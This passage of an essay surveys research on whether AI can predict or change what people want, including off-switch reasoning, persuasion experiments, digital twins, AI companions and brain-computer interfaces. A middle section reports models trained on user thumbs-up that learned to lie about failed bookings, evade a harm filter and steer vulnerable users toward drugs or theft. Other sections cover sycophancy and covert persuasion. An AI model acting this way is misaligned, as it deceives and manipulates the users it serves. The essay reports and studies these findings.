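A further difficulty for a merged mind is that somebody has to work out what the woman would want if the AI had not influenced her. That may be manageable after a week with a new app. After an AI has done much of her thinking for twenty years, it is hard to say what she would be like without its influence, let alone where she would want to live.

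Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, prefers to keep the AI uncertain about what people want. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which he co-wrote in 2016, a person and a robot both earn reward according to the person's reward function, which the robot does not know at first and has to learn from what the person does. *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper by the same group that AXRP (2021) discussed with one of its authors, explains why such a robot would let a person switch it off.

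Suppose the AI has found a house and could pay the deposit tonight. It thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the woman would love the house (worth 10) and a 0.4 chance that she would hate it (worth −10). If it pays without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it asks, she will say yes only if she loves the house, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The AI therefore asks without being forced to, because her answer helps it get a better result.

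The benefit of asking shrinks as the AI gets to know her. When it is 98 per cent sure, paying without asking is worth 9.6 and asking is worth 9.8, so even a slight delay can make asking not worthwhile. The benefit also depends on her knowing what she wants. If she often said no to houses she would have loved, a confident AI would do better to ignore her.

More importantly, uncertainty does not settle whether the AI should learn what she wants now or what she will want later. If its job is to find out what she will want by the time she moves, it can first show her the flat with the balcony, which may change what she wants, and then sincerely ask her and wait for the answer.

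Russell's approach also has a practical problem. In *Assistance Zero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues call it a promising alternative to training on ratings because it removes incentives to deceive the user. But they note that the calculations quickly become intractable, so researchers had previously explored it only in simple settings.

Developers could instead avoid scoring wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an AI to increase how much a person's own actions affect their surroundings, without inferring what the person wants. In tests, this helped simulated people in a cooking game and on a grid full of obstacles. Like the AI in Musk's suggestion about freedom of action, such an AI would gain nothing by talking the woman into a flat. But because it would not infer that she wanted a house, she would still have to do much of the choosing. Advocates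 of merging usually hope for an AI that needs less instruction.

### Training on a thumbs-up

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models would find these strategies by themselves. The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model towards the conversations users liked and away from those they disliked, then repeated the process with the new version.

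In one set of conversations, users asked for help with a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down when told about it. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it questioned whether the user really wanted to make the trip, for instance by bringing up the weather in New York. Like the example of the flat with the balcony, questioning the trip replaces a want that the AI cannot satisfy with one that it can.

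Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by having another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped lying about bookings but became more likely to talk users out of booking, and the filter was worse at spotting that. A lie is fairly easy to recognise in a transcript, but a doubtful remark about the weather looks like ordinary helpfulness.

The researchers also simulated people who told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by drugs, violence or theft. When only 2 per cent of these users rewarded encouragement to give in, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did so even when the background information did not explicitly describe them as gullible.

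Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. Even when ordinary safety examples made up three-quarters of the training data, they did little to stop the harmful advice, but they improved the model's scores on those tests. A developer who relied on the tests might have thought the model was getting safer.

When the researchers gave the trained model a private place to reason before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. This reasoning may not reveal what produced the advice, but it suggests that asking an AI is a poor way to find out whether a nudge was for someone's own good.

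The experiments have important limits. In one scenario, simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more of them tried it. But these users were set up to enjoy the harmful choice and give better ratings afterwards, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. The researchers also trained the model on conversations of only one or two turns, because training on longer ones was unstable. The results therefore show that a model can learn to flatter, deceive and steer people within a short chat, but not that it can gradually change what somebody wants over years.

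The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to Llama. Williams and colleagues also cite a separate study in which training on human raters' feedback had similar effects when less was at stake. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered users, and later said that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

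## How well present AI predicts and changes what people want

The users in Williams and colleagues' experiments were language models playing people. Researchers have also studied real people, mostly to measure how well AI predicts their choices and how much it can change their opinions. Only a few studies come close to measuring whether AI can change what people want as an end in itself.

If the woman's AI forecasts that she will order noodles, it has predicted a choice. If it convinces her that the dumplings next door are fresher, it has changed an opinion, but she still wants a good dinner. If chatting with it over meals for a year makes her lose interest in eating with friends, the AI has changed a final goal. An AI could be very good at predicting choices and changing opinions but still be unable to change final goals.

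### Predicting choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. The researchers started with Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model, and trained it on written records of 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than ten million choices. They left a tenth of the participants out of the training data to test the model on.

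Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person made. Models that psychologists had built for particular tasks gave it about 57 per cent, and Llama without the extra training gave it about 56 per cent. Centaur outperformed the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. It also worked on new versions of old experiments, such as a game about spaceships that other researchers had retold with magic carpets.

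*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts well, but questions whether this makes it a theory of how the mind works. That question is important for psychologists but matters less to the woman, because a company can profit from knowing what she will order even if its model works nothing like her brain.

For her, a bigger limitation is that researchers usually gave the participants their goal, such as collecting as much treasure as possible. Centaur's success therefore mostly shows that AI can predict how people will pursue a given goal. It is weaker evidence that AI could predict which goals people would choose for themselves.

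Other researchers have tried to predict specific individuals by building "digital twins", in which a language model is given information about one person and asked to answer as that person would. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Park and colleagues, who made twins of over 1,000 people from interview transcripts. The twins reproduced people's answers to a long social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. If someone repeated 80 per cent of their original answers, their twin would match about 68 per cent of those original answers.

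Later tests have had weaker results. *Twin-2K-500* is a public collection of answers from more than 2,000 people to over 500 questions. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports 19 new studies given both to people from this panel and to their twins. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The twins did only a little better than a language model that had no information about the individual. They also tended to stereotype people and to answer more rationally than people do.

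Both results can be true. If nine people in ten approve of something, twins that always approve will be right 90 per cent of the time, even though they cannot identify who disapproves. Correlation reveals this weakness because it depends on telling people apart. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) makes the general point that a twin can pass at one level and fail at another. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) therefore treats twins' answers as forecasts, and separately tests how many real people's answers they could replace.

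An AI that had handled the woman's messages and meals for years would have far more data about her than 500 survey answers, and her dinner order is probably easier to predict than her views on an unfamiliar subject. So despite these failures, an AI might still learn to guess her order 98 times in 100. But nobody has shown that it could be as accurate about the choices that matter most to her, such as whether to emigrate.

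### Changing opinions in one conversation

AI can change someone's mind without a good model of that person. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people, in which leading AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in the UK how far they agreed with a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, and then had them chat by text with an AI or a human who tried to change their mind. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included members of the public, people who had qualified through a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight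 hours on paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. Some of them later tried again after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

The table shows how many points each group moved people, compared with a chat about something non-political.

| Persuader | Points moved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
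| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Groups that made more claims were more persuasive. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well, and people could barely tell when a persuader was wrong.

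Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. This distinction is useful but hard to apply when someone receives 37 claims in 15 minutes, because almost nobody would check them all, even though they are free to.

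Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could get people to donate money. After the conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI increased the average donation by about 21p, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by about 7p.

This was a real decision with a small cost, so it is better evidence than a change on a rating scale. But the researchers had told the AI to focus on what donations achieve. People who already cared about children could have given more because they learned their money would help, without coming to care about anything new. When the researchers followed up about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

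The changes in opinion faded too. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect was still detectable, which is impressive for a single text chat, but much weaker than the "one-shot" that Musk predicted.

It may also be easier to weaken people's views than to strengthen them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but found no evidence that AI could make them more confident. If personal wants work the same way, an AI trying to get the woman to give up on a house by the sea would have the easier job, because it would only have to make her less sure that she wants one.

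### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to discuss an assigned subject with a partner that was obviously trying to persuade them. Most people who open a chatbot want help with something else. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in that situation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

The researchers built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks. One group had an ordinary chatbot. Another had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The third group had the ordinary chatbot and then,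 after the eight weeks, one conversation that was openly about basic income.

The researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote. One open conversation moved the vote by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of quiet argument moved it by 1 point, an effect that might really be zero given the uncertainty.

Part of the explanation is that the chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and the subject never came up for 40 per cent of the people it was supposed to persuade, even though the researchers had added an economics news story and suggested topics to create more openings.

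But lack of opportunity can't explain the whole difference. On a five-point scale, the open conversation moved opinion by 0.49 points. The secret instructions raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If those conversations had worked as well as the open one, the average effect would have been about 0.51 × 0.49, or 0.25 points, but it was only 0.05. The people who encountered the argument moved by only about 0.09 points, probably because a couple of sentences in a conversation about something else are much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

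Hackenburg and colleagues' results therefore measure how well AI can persuade people once they have sat down for a conversation meant to persuade them. To estimate its influence in ordinary life, we would also need to know how often people have such conversations, and how much weaker persuasion is when it occurs in a conversation about something else, such as a tax return. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the abilities AI shows in studies have not carried over outside them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks this is probably true.

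Not all of this would reassure someone merged with an AI. A chatbot may go weeks without a chance to bring up basic income, but an AI that arranges the woman's dinner has a chance to persuade her every evening. Velez and colleagues' participants could also stop using the chatbot. Those with the secret version were slightly more likely to feel that it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Stopping would be much harder if the AI did half of someone's thinking.

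In a smaller experiment in the third week of the same study, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which described it more favorably to some than to others. This moved opinions about half as much as the open conversation about basic income did, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later.

However, the views on basic income of participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for persuasion didn't change more than those of participants with the fewest, even though the first group went on to have more than twice as many persuasive conversations. The researchers had deliberately kept the chatbot restrained and changed only its instructions. A company that trained its AI to persuade might change people's views more, though it would run a greater risk of being noticed.

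### Finishing people's sentences

A writing assistant makes suggestions while the person is already working out what to say, so it doesn't have to find the right moment to offer them. It is probably the closest thing in everyday use to Musk's extra layer of the mind, which would contribute to thoughts as they form.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected what they wrote and shifted the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

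A team led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman found much the same on weightier issues. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments with 2,582 people, whose views moved towards the assistant's. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the issues included the death penalty and whether people with serious criminal convictions should be able to vote, and that few people realise that AI is nudging them. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions had more effect than giving people arguments to read, perhaps because people tend to believe what they have written themselves.

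The researchers also warned some participants, either before or after they wrote, that the assistant was biased, and their views shifted anyway. This casts doubt on the idea that a caption under the dumpling photographs would protect the woman. An influence that works despite a warning may not count as covert in Colburn's sense. But the warning was general, and people might resist better if the assistant explained each suggestion as it made it.

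People also adopt an AI's errors. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether sets of 12 faces were more sad or more happy overall, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time, and their own judgements became more biased over time. Participants had little reason to care about these answers, but an AI might also shift how people judge things that matter more to them, such as an offer or a friend.

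*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 233 people on decisions closer to everyday life, such as what to buy and how to handle a conflict. Participants were more likely to move towards options that were bad for them when the AI had a hidden aim. Even here, people may have changed their minds about which product would suit them while still wanting the same things from it.

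### Liking an AI and wanting it

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something (enjoying it) from wanting it (feeling driven to get it). Kent Berridge, who ran the salt-lever experiment with Robinson, did much of the research behind this distinction. Liking and wanting usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes that no longer give much pleasure.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether AI companions could separate them. They made five versions of one language model by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity. The warmest version joked, talked about its feelings and showed an interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and asked them to talk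 to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

At first, people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap was only 4 points. People also became sadder over time about their conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster among those with a warm version. After a month, people who had talked to a warm version were more interested in having an AI companion in future, by about 6 points out of 100. A separate group who had talked to the AI only once showed no such difference a month later.

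The researchers also looked at each person's trend and found that wanting rose while liking fell in 23 per cent of participants. About a quarter would have shown this pattern if scores had changed at random, so the comparison between versions is better evidence. A warm version led about 4 more people in every 100 to show the pattern than a cold one did. A warm version that talked about personal and emotional subjects led about 9 more in every 100 to show it than a cold one that talked about politics.

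Using a warm version for a month did not make people measurably happier, healthier or less lonely. People found a moderately warm version most attractive, and the researchers calculated that typical AI models released in 2025 were already fairly close to it.

Of the experiments on chatbots, this one comes closest to measuring a change in what people want. But the researchers measured wanting mostly by asking participants how sad they felt when conversations ended, and sadness increased most in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI. And someone who wants an AI companion may only want company, in which case the AI is a new means to an old goal. To show that people had come to want the AI for its own sake, researchers would need to find people who still preferred it when human company was just as easy to get.

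*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study based on interviews with young adults who had AI partners, suggests why that test would be hard to run. Participants said they had become more invested because the AI was always available, demanded little effort and spared them the guilt of burdening other people. These qualities make it more convenient than any friend. Participants brought the AI into their daily routines and imagined a future with it. But the study has no comparison group, and people who agree to an interview about an AI partner probably aren't typical of those who try one.

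### How much it helps to know the person

The evidence so far is mixed on whether an AI influences people more when it has more information about them. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, some versions of the AI could draw on a person's earlier conversations. People noticed this and saw the AI as a little more like a friend, but they didn't find it more engaging.

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with an AI about relationships every day for five days. The AI had a summary of their earlier chats, a profile based on a long questionnaire, or no personal information. Most of the changes in how people saw the AI, such as how close to it they felt, came from talking to it repeatedly rather than from what it had been told about them. Giving the AI personal information did affect how people shared information and took advice. The paper also describes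 earlier research in which tailoring political arguments to a person made them little more persuasive, and another study in which matching messages to someone's personality made them noticeably more persuasive.

This is some evidence against the idea that an AI would control the woman through a detailed model of her. With present systems, giving someone many arguments or spending a lot of time with them seems to matter more. But a questionnaire and five days of chat summaries contain much less information about a person than ten years of her private messages, so a much better model of her might still make a difference.

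### Flattery and handing over judgement

A person who has quarrelled with a friend usually wants to be right, and often also wants the friend back. A flattering chatbot can serve the first want at the expense of the second. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a live experiment in which people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot flattered them were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were keener to use it again.

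This might be a change in what people wanted or in what they believed about the quarrel, since someone who has decided that a friend behaved badly could care about friendship as much as ever. Either way, the friend doesn't get an apology. A company that judged the chatbot by its users' ratings would have concluded that flattery improved it.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar problems in ordinary use in *Who's in Charge?*. The study, led by Anthropic researchers, used the company's models to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, without people reading the transcripts. It looked for conversations that might distort users' beliefs, replace their values with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values.

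Severe cases of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but milder ones were common in some areas. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of these problems, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. Some users asked the AI to write their romantic messages word for word and tell them when to send them. A few later regretted what they had sent, saying things like "it wasn't me." Other users called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

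Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The conversations also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, although Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the AI, its users or the kind of user who leaves feedback had changed.

The study found people who had acted on false beliefs or against their own values, but no one whose value judgements had clearly become inauthentic. It could have missed such people because the researchers had only single conversations and had to look for signs such as regret, which a person whose values had really changed would not feel. For example, if Sally had used a chatbot on the morning after the psychologists replaced her values, her chats would have contained no complaints.

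### Longer exposure through social media

Social media feeds have influenced far more people than chatbots have, and for far longer. The software that ranks their posts learns from what holds people's attention. In 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to study more than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number on Instagram. They showed some users posts in chronological order and left the others with their usual feeds. After three months around the US election, the chronological group was spending less time on the apps and seeing quite different posts, but their political attitudes had hardly changed compared with the other group's.

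A later experiment on X had a different result. In 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned almost 5,000 American users to either the ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched to the ranked feed became somewhat more conservative on some questions, including which policies they thought most important. Switching it off didn't reverse this, probably because the feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards.

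There is also evidence that a feed can affect how much people want to use it. In 2018 Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The users were slightly happier without Facebook. Weeks after they could return, they were still using it about a fifth less than people who had never stopped. Presumably some of their earlier use came from a habit that had weakened.

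Kirk and colleagues found something similar with AI companions. Technology companies may find it easier to make people want their products than to change people's political views. That would still matter to the woman, because the more time she wants to spend with the AI, the less she wants to spend on other things.

### What nobody has tested

No study has tested whether years of close contact with an AI can permanently change someone's final goals. The longest of the chatbot experiments lasted about three months, including the time participants spent getting used to the system, and the longest follow-up came ten months after a single conversation. No one has tested an AI that can change a person's wants by stimulating their brain, either. Mr B's sudden love of Johnny Cash suggests that stimulation can alter a taste, but his doctors hadn't intended this change and no AI was choosing his music.

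A good test would have to separate wants from beliefs. Suppose that after five years with an AI, the woman no longer wants a house by the sea. Researchers could correct anything false it had told her about cliffs and prices, take it away for several months, and ask her again. If she wanted the house again, the AI had probably been affecting her beliefs or her mood. If she still didn't, her goal itself might have changed. But people's goals change in five years anyway, so the researchers would need to compare her with a large group of similar people who had lived without such an AI for just as long.

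It would be hard to find people willing to do without AI for five years, and an ethics committee is unlikely to approve a trial designed to change what people live for. AI companies already have years of conversations with the same users, and could check whether what those users ask for has changed. But without a comparison group, they would struggle to separate the AI's influence from the effects of getting older, changing jobs or having children.

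## What brain implants show about choosing the goal and leaving the means to a machine

The nearest thing to a merged human-AI mind that researchers can study is a paralysed person with a brain-computer interface and a machine that helps carry out what the person is trying to do. When Noland Arbaugh plays chess through his Neuralink implant, he picks the move and steers the cursor himself. A robot arm is harder to steer than a cursor because it has many joints and brain signals are noisy. Engineers therefore often use shared control, also called shared autonomy, in which the person indicates a goal and the machine infers it and does part of the work. This is roughly Musk's division of labour, tested on tabletop tasks.

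### How the machine guesses the goal

Muelling, Venkatraman and colleagues (2015), in *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation*, tested shared control with two paralysed people who had electrodes in their brains. A camera finds the objects on a table, and the computer gives each one a starting probability of being the goal. As the person moves the arm, the computer compares its path so far with the best path to each object. If the arm has taken a long detour for someone who wanted the ball, the ball becomes less likely. The computer picks the likeliest object, plans how to grasp it, and blends that plan with the person's commands:

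movement = (1 − α) × machine's plan + α × person's command

The number α is the person's share of control. It falls as the machine grows more confident, but rises again if the person's commands differ sharply from the plan, so that the person can depart from it.

Without this help, neither person managed to pick up an object and move it to a platform in 15 attempts. With it, one succeeded 13 times and the other 8 times. If a person's brain signal would have closed the hand too early, the system suppressed it.

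Suppose the woman has an arm like this, with a cup of tea and a cup of coffee in front of her. Her brain signal is four times likelier if she wants the tea than if she wants the coffee. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds by four:

odds of tea after the signal = odds of tea before × 4

If the machine starts with the two cups equally likely, her signal raises the odds of tea from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80 per cent. But if she has chosen coffee on nine mornings out of ten, the same signal raises the odds of tea only from 1:9 to 4:9, or 31 per cent. The machine then reaches for the coffee, even though her signal pointed to tea.

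She can overrule her habits by persisting, as long as each new signal is independent evidence. The table shows the probability of tea after several signals of the same strength.

| Signals for tea | Tea starts at 50% | Tea starts at 10% | Tea starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 31% | 4% |
| 2 | 94% | 64% | 14% |
| 3 | 98% | 88% | 39% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 97% | 72% |

The machine's arithmetic is correct. Suppose a single signal indicates the right cup 80 per cent of the time. A machine that followed the signal would fetch the right cup on 80 mornings out of 100. One that combined the signal with her habits would fetch coffee every time, because coffee would remain more likely whichever cup the signal indicated. It would be right on the 90 mornings when she wants coffee and wrong on the 10 when she wants tea. The second machine is more accurate, but her signal cannot affect what it fetches.

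Muelling and colleagues avoided this by giving every object the same starting probability. When an experimenter told one participant which of two blocks to pick up, 32 of 36 attempts succeeded, and only one of the four failures happened because the machine had inferred the wrong goal.

Other designs hold back when the machine is unsure of the goal. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) argues that help should shrink as uncertainty grows. The system in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) looks for movements that help with several goals at once, so it could bring the arm closer to both cups while waiting for a clearer signal.

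The woman may also not know which object the machine is reaching for until it grabs one. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a robot that estimates with high confidence that its user wants a tissue, and takes a direct route that could equally lead to a cup. It proposes having the robot move in a way that makes its target obvious, so the user can correct it early.

### Who writes the list of goals

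A machine can only choose among the goals on its list. If the list contains only the tea and the coffee, and the woman wants to push both cups off the table, no signal from her will lead the machine to that goal, because the goal starts with a probability of zero, which repeatedly multiplying by four can't change.

In standard systems the designer writes this list in advance, according to *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own system uses a language model to propose goals from a description of the scene, such as opening the oven or cleaning a plate, and to propose new ones as the scene changes. The system helps only when one goal passes 80 per cent, and then gives the machine's plan a tenth of the weight. Twelve people tried it with a joystick, and eleven preferred it to the alternatives. Participants complained that one rival system "often resisted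 their inputs" and that another kept interrupting them with wrong guesses.

This list is much broader than one a designer could write by hand. But it is limited to what a language model expects people to want in a kitchen, and the system discards goals that the model has proposed only once. When a person's movements fit none of the goals, the system rightly returns full control to them, but this means that people get the least help when they want something unusual.

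### AI copilots

The best-known recent test of AI help for a brain-computer interface recorded brain activity through a cap of electrodes rather than an implant. Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, described it in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). There were four participants, three without motor impairment and one paralysed from the waist down, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025). The paralysed man steered by trying to move his left leg, his right leg or both, or by keeping still.

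One task was to move a cursor to targets arranged in a ring and hold it on each for half a second. According to an earlier version of the study, *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024), the AI copilot learned in a simulation, where it was rewarded for moving a cursor towards the correct target. In the real task, it estimated a probability for each of nine possible targets and pulled the cursor towards them accordingly.

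The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that the paralysed man hit targets 3.9 times as fast with the copilot, and the others 2.1 times as fast. In the earlier version's data, most of the gain came after people touched the target. The typical time they needed to settle on it fell from 4.7 seconds to almost nothing, while the time they took to touch it did not clearly shorten.

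The other task was to move four blocks to four crosses with a robot arm. The arm picked up a block automatically when it came within an inch of one, and put it down near a cross. The paralysed man took about six and a half minutes and put 93 per cent of the blocks in the right place. He could not complete this task without the AI. On one early attempt, the arm picked up a different block from the one he was supposed to move.

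The researchers told participants where to move the cursor and which block to put on which cross, so the AI had to infer a goal that the participant had been given. Researchers also chose the targets for the blocks in Muelling and colleagues' experiment. These results therefore concern motor goals, such as where a hand or cursor should go. They show that a machine can do much of the work of reaching a goal when everyone agrees on it, but nobody tested what happens when the participant would rather do something else.

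In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), the neuroengineer Eduardo Fernández said the copilot reduced mental effort without taking control away from the user. He also pointed out that the study had only one patient and that its tasks were unlike those of daily life. But Lee and colleagues warned that sharing control more fully could reduce people's autonomy and frustrate them.

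### Feeling in control

People do not always prefer the help that makes them fastest. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, people finished sooner and with less effort when the machine helped with all the possible goals at once, but they tended to prefer a simpler system that helped only after it had predicted a single goal. Some of their commands opposed the machine's help even when it had identified the goal correctly, apparently because they wanted to get there another way. In a later version, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), people showed no clear preference when grasping objects but preferred the more active help in a harder feeding task.

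In *Assistron*, Song, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a robot arm that takes spoken instructions, makes the large movements itself, and asks the person to take over with a joystick for the delicate parts. Users rated this arrangement as easier and more efficient than steering the arm themselves, but they trusted it somewhat less and felt less directly in charge.

Psychologists call the feeling of causing something the sense of agency. They can measure it indirectly, because people tend to perceive a deliberate action and its result as closer together in time than they really are. In 2012, Bruno Berberian and colleagues used this measure with people supervising a simulated aircraft. The more of the work the automation did, the weaker this illusion became.

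Brain-computer interfaces complicate this result. In 2015, Nathan Evans, Olaf Blanke and colleagues asked people to move a cursor by imagining movements, and sometimes made the cursor depart from what the decoder had read. This usually made people feel less in control. But when the computer was correcting a badly controlled movement, more correction could make them feel more in control.

A person can therefore feel in charge of a movement that a machine mostly produced, as long as it goes where they wanted. This is welcome when they are trying to hit a target, but it also means that feeling in charge may not show whether they or the machine set the goal. The feeling depends heavily on whether the result matches the goal, and the result would still match if the machine had influenced the goal too.

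### Whose words they are

Bradford Smith, the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, has ALS and cannot speak. He types by moving a cursor with his brain signals, which is slow, so he sometimes has the chatbot Grok draft his replies. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," he said (Tangermann, *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies*). When a friend asked what to give a girlfriend who loved horses, Smith chose an AI-suggested reply that recommended a bouquet of carrots, delivered in a clone of his old voice. He thought the idea was creative and funny, and readily admitted that it had come from the AI.

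If a program offers four replies, choosing one supplies two bits of information, however long the reply is. The AI supplied the joke, but Smith wanted to help his friend, recognised that the joke was good, and could have turned down every option. Politicians use speechwriters in much the same way, and are rightly held responsible for what they read out. But a politician can easily speak without one, while Smith has to decide whether each sentence of his own is worth the time it takes him to type.

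The neurologist Eran Klein described this as a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Tangermann worries instead that Musk controls the company that made the implant, the company that made Grok, and the social network where Smith posted the replies. There is no evidence that Musk has influenced what Smith says. But co-writing experiments have found that an assistant's suggestions can shift the writer's own opinions, and Smith would struggle to notice if that happened to him.

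A faster implant would make him less dependent on drafts. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes another man with ALS, whose implant reads his brain activity as he tries to speak. Over nearly two years, he kept a full-time job and used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present. He communicated almost two million words at an average of 56 words a minute, and rated 92 per cent of his sentences as at least mostly correct.

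This is good evidence for the useful part of Musk's bandwidth argument, since a man who can produce his own sentences at that speed has much less need to pick from somebody else's. Software may still affect the result, because speech decoders commonly use a language model to choose between words when the brain signals are unclear. A rarely used word therefore needs stronger evidence, just as the tea did.

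### Devices that change moods and cravings

Smith's implant reads intended movements, and so do implants that decode speech, because speaking involves moving the lips, tongue and throat. Closed-loop devices come closer to a person's wants. They record a signal from the brain and stimulate the brain when the signal meets some condition, as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold.

In 2021, Katherine Scangos and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, described a woman with severe depression that other treatments had not relieved. They found a pattern of fast activity in her amygdala that tended to appear when her symptoms were bad. They implanted a device that detected this pattern and responded with six seconds of stimulation near her ventral striatum, a region involved in reward and motivation. It could deliver this stimulation up to 300 times a day. Within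 two weeks her score on a standard depression scale had fallen by more than half, and some months later she was in remission.

A year later, a team led by Casey Halpern reported a similar treatment for appetite. Two people with severe obesity and binge eating received implants that detected slow activity in the nucleus accumbens associated with their cravings and responded by stimulating the region. Over six months, both binged less often, felt more in control of their eating and lost weight.

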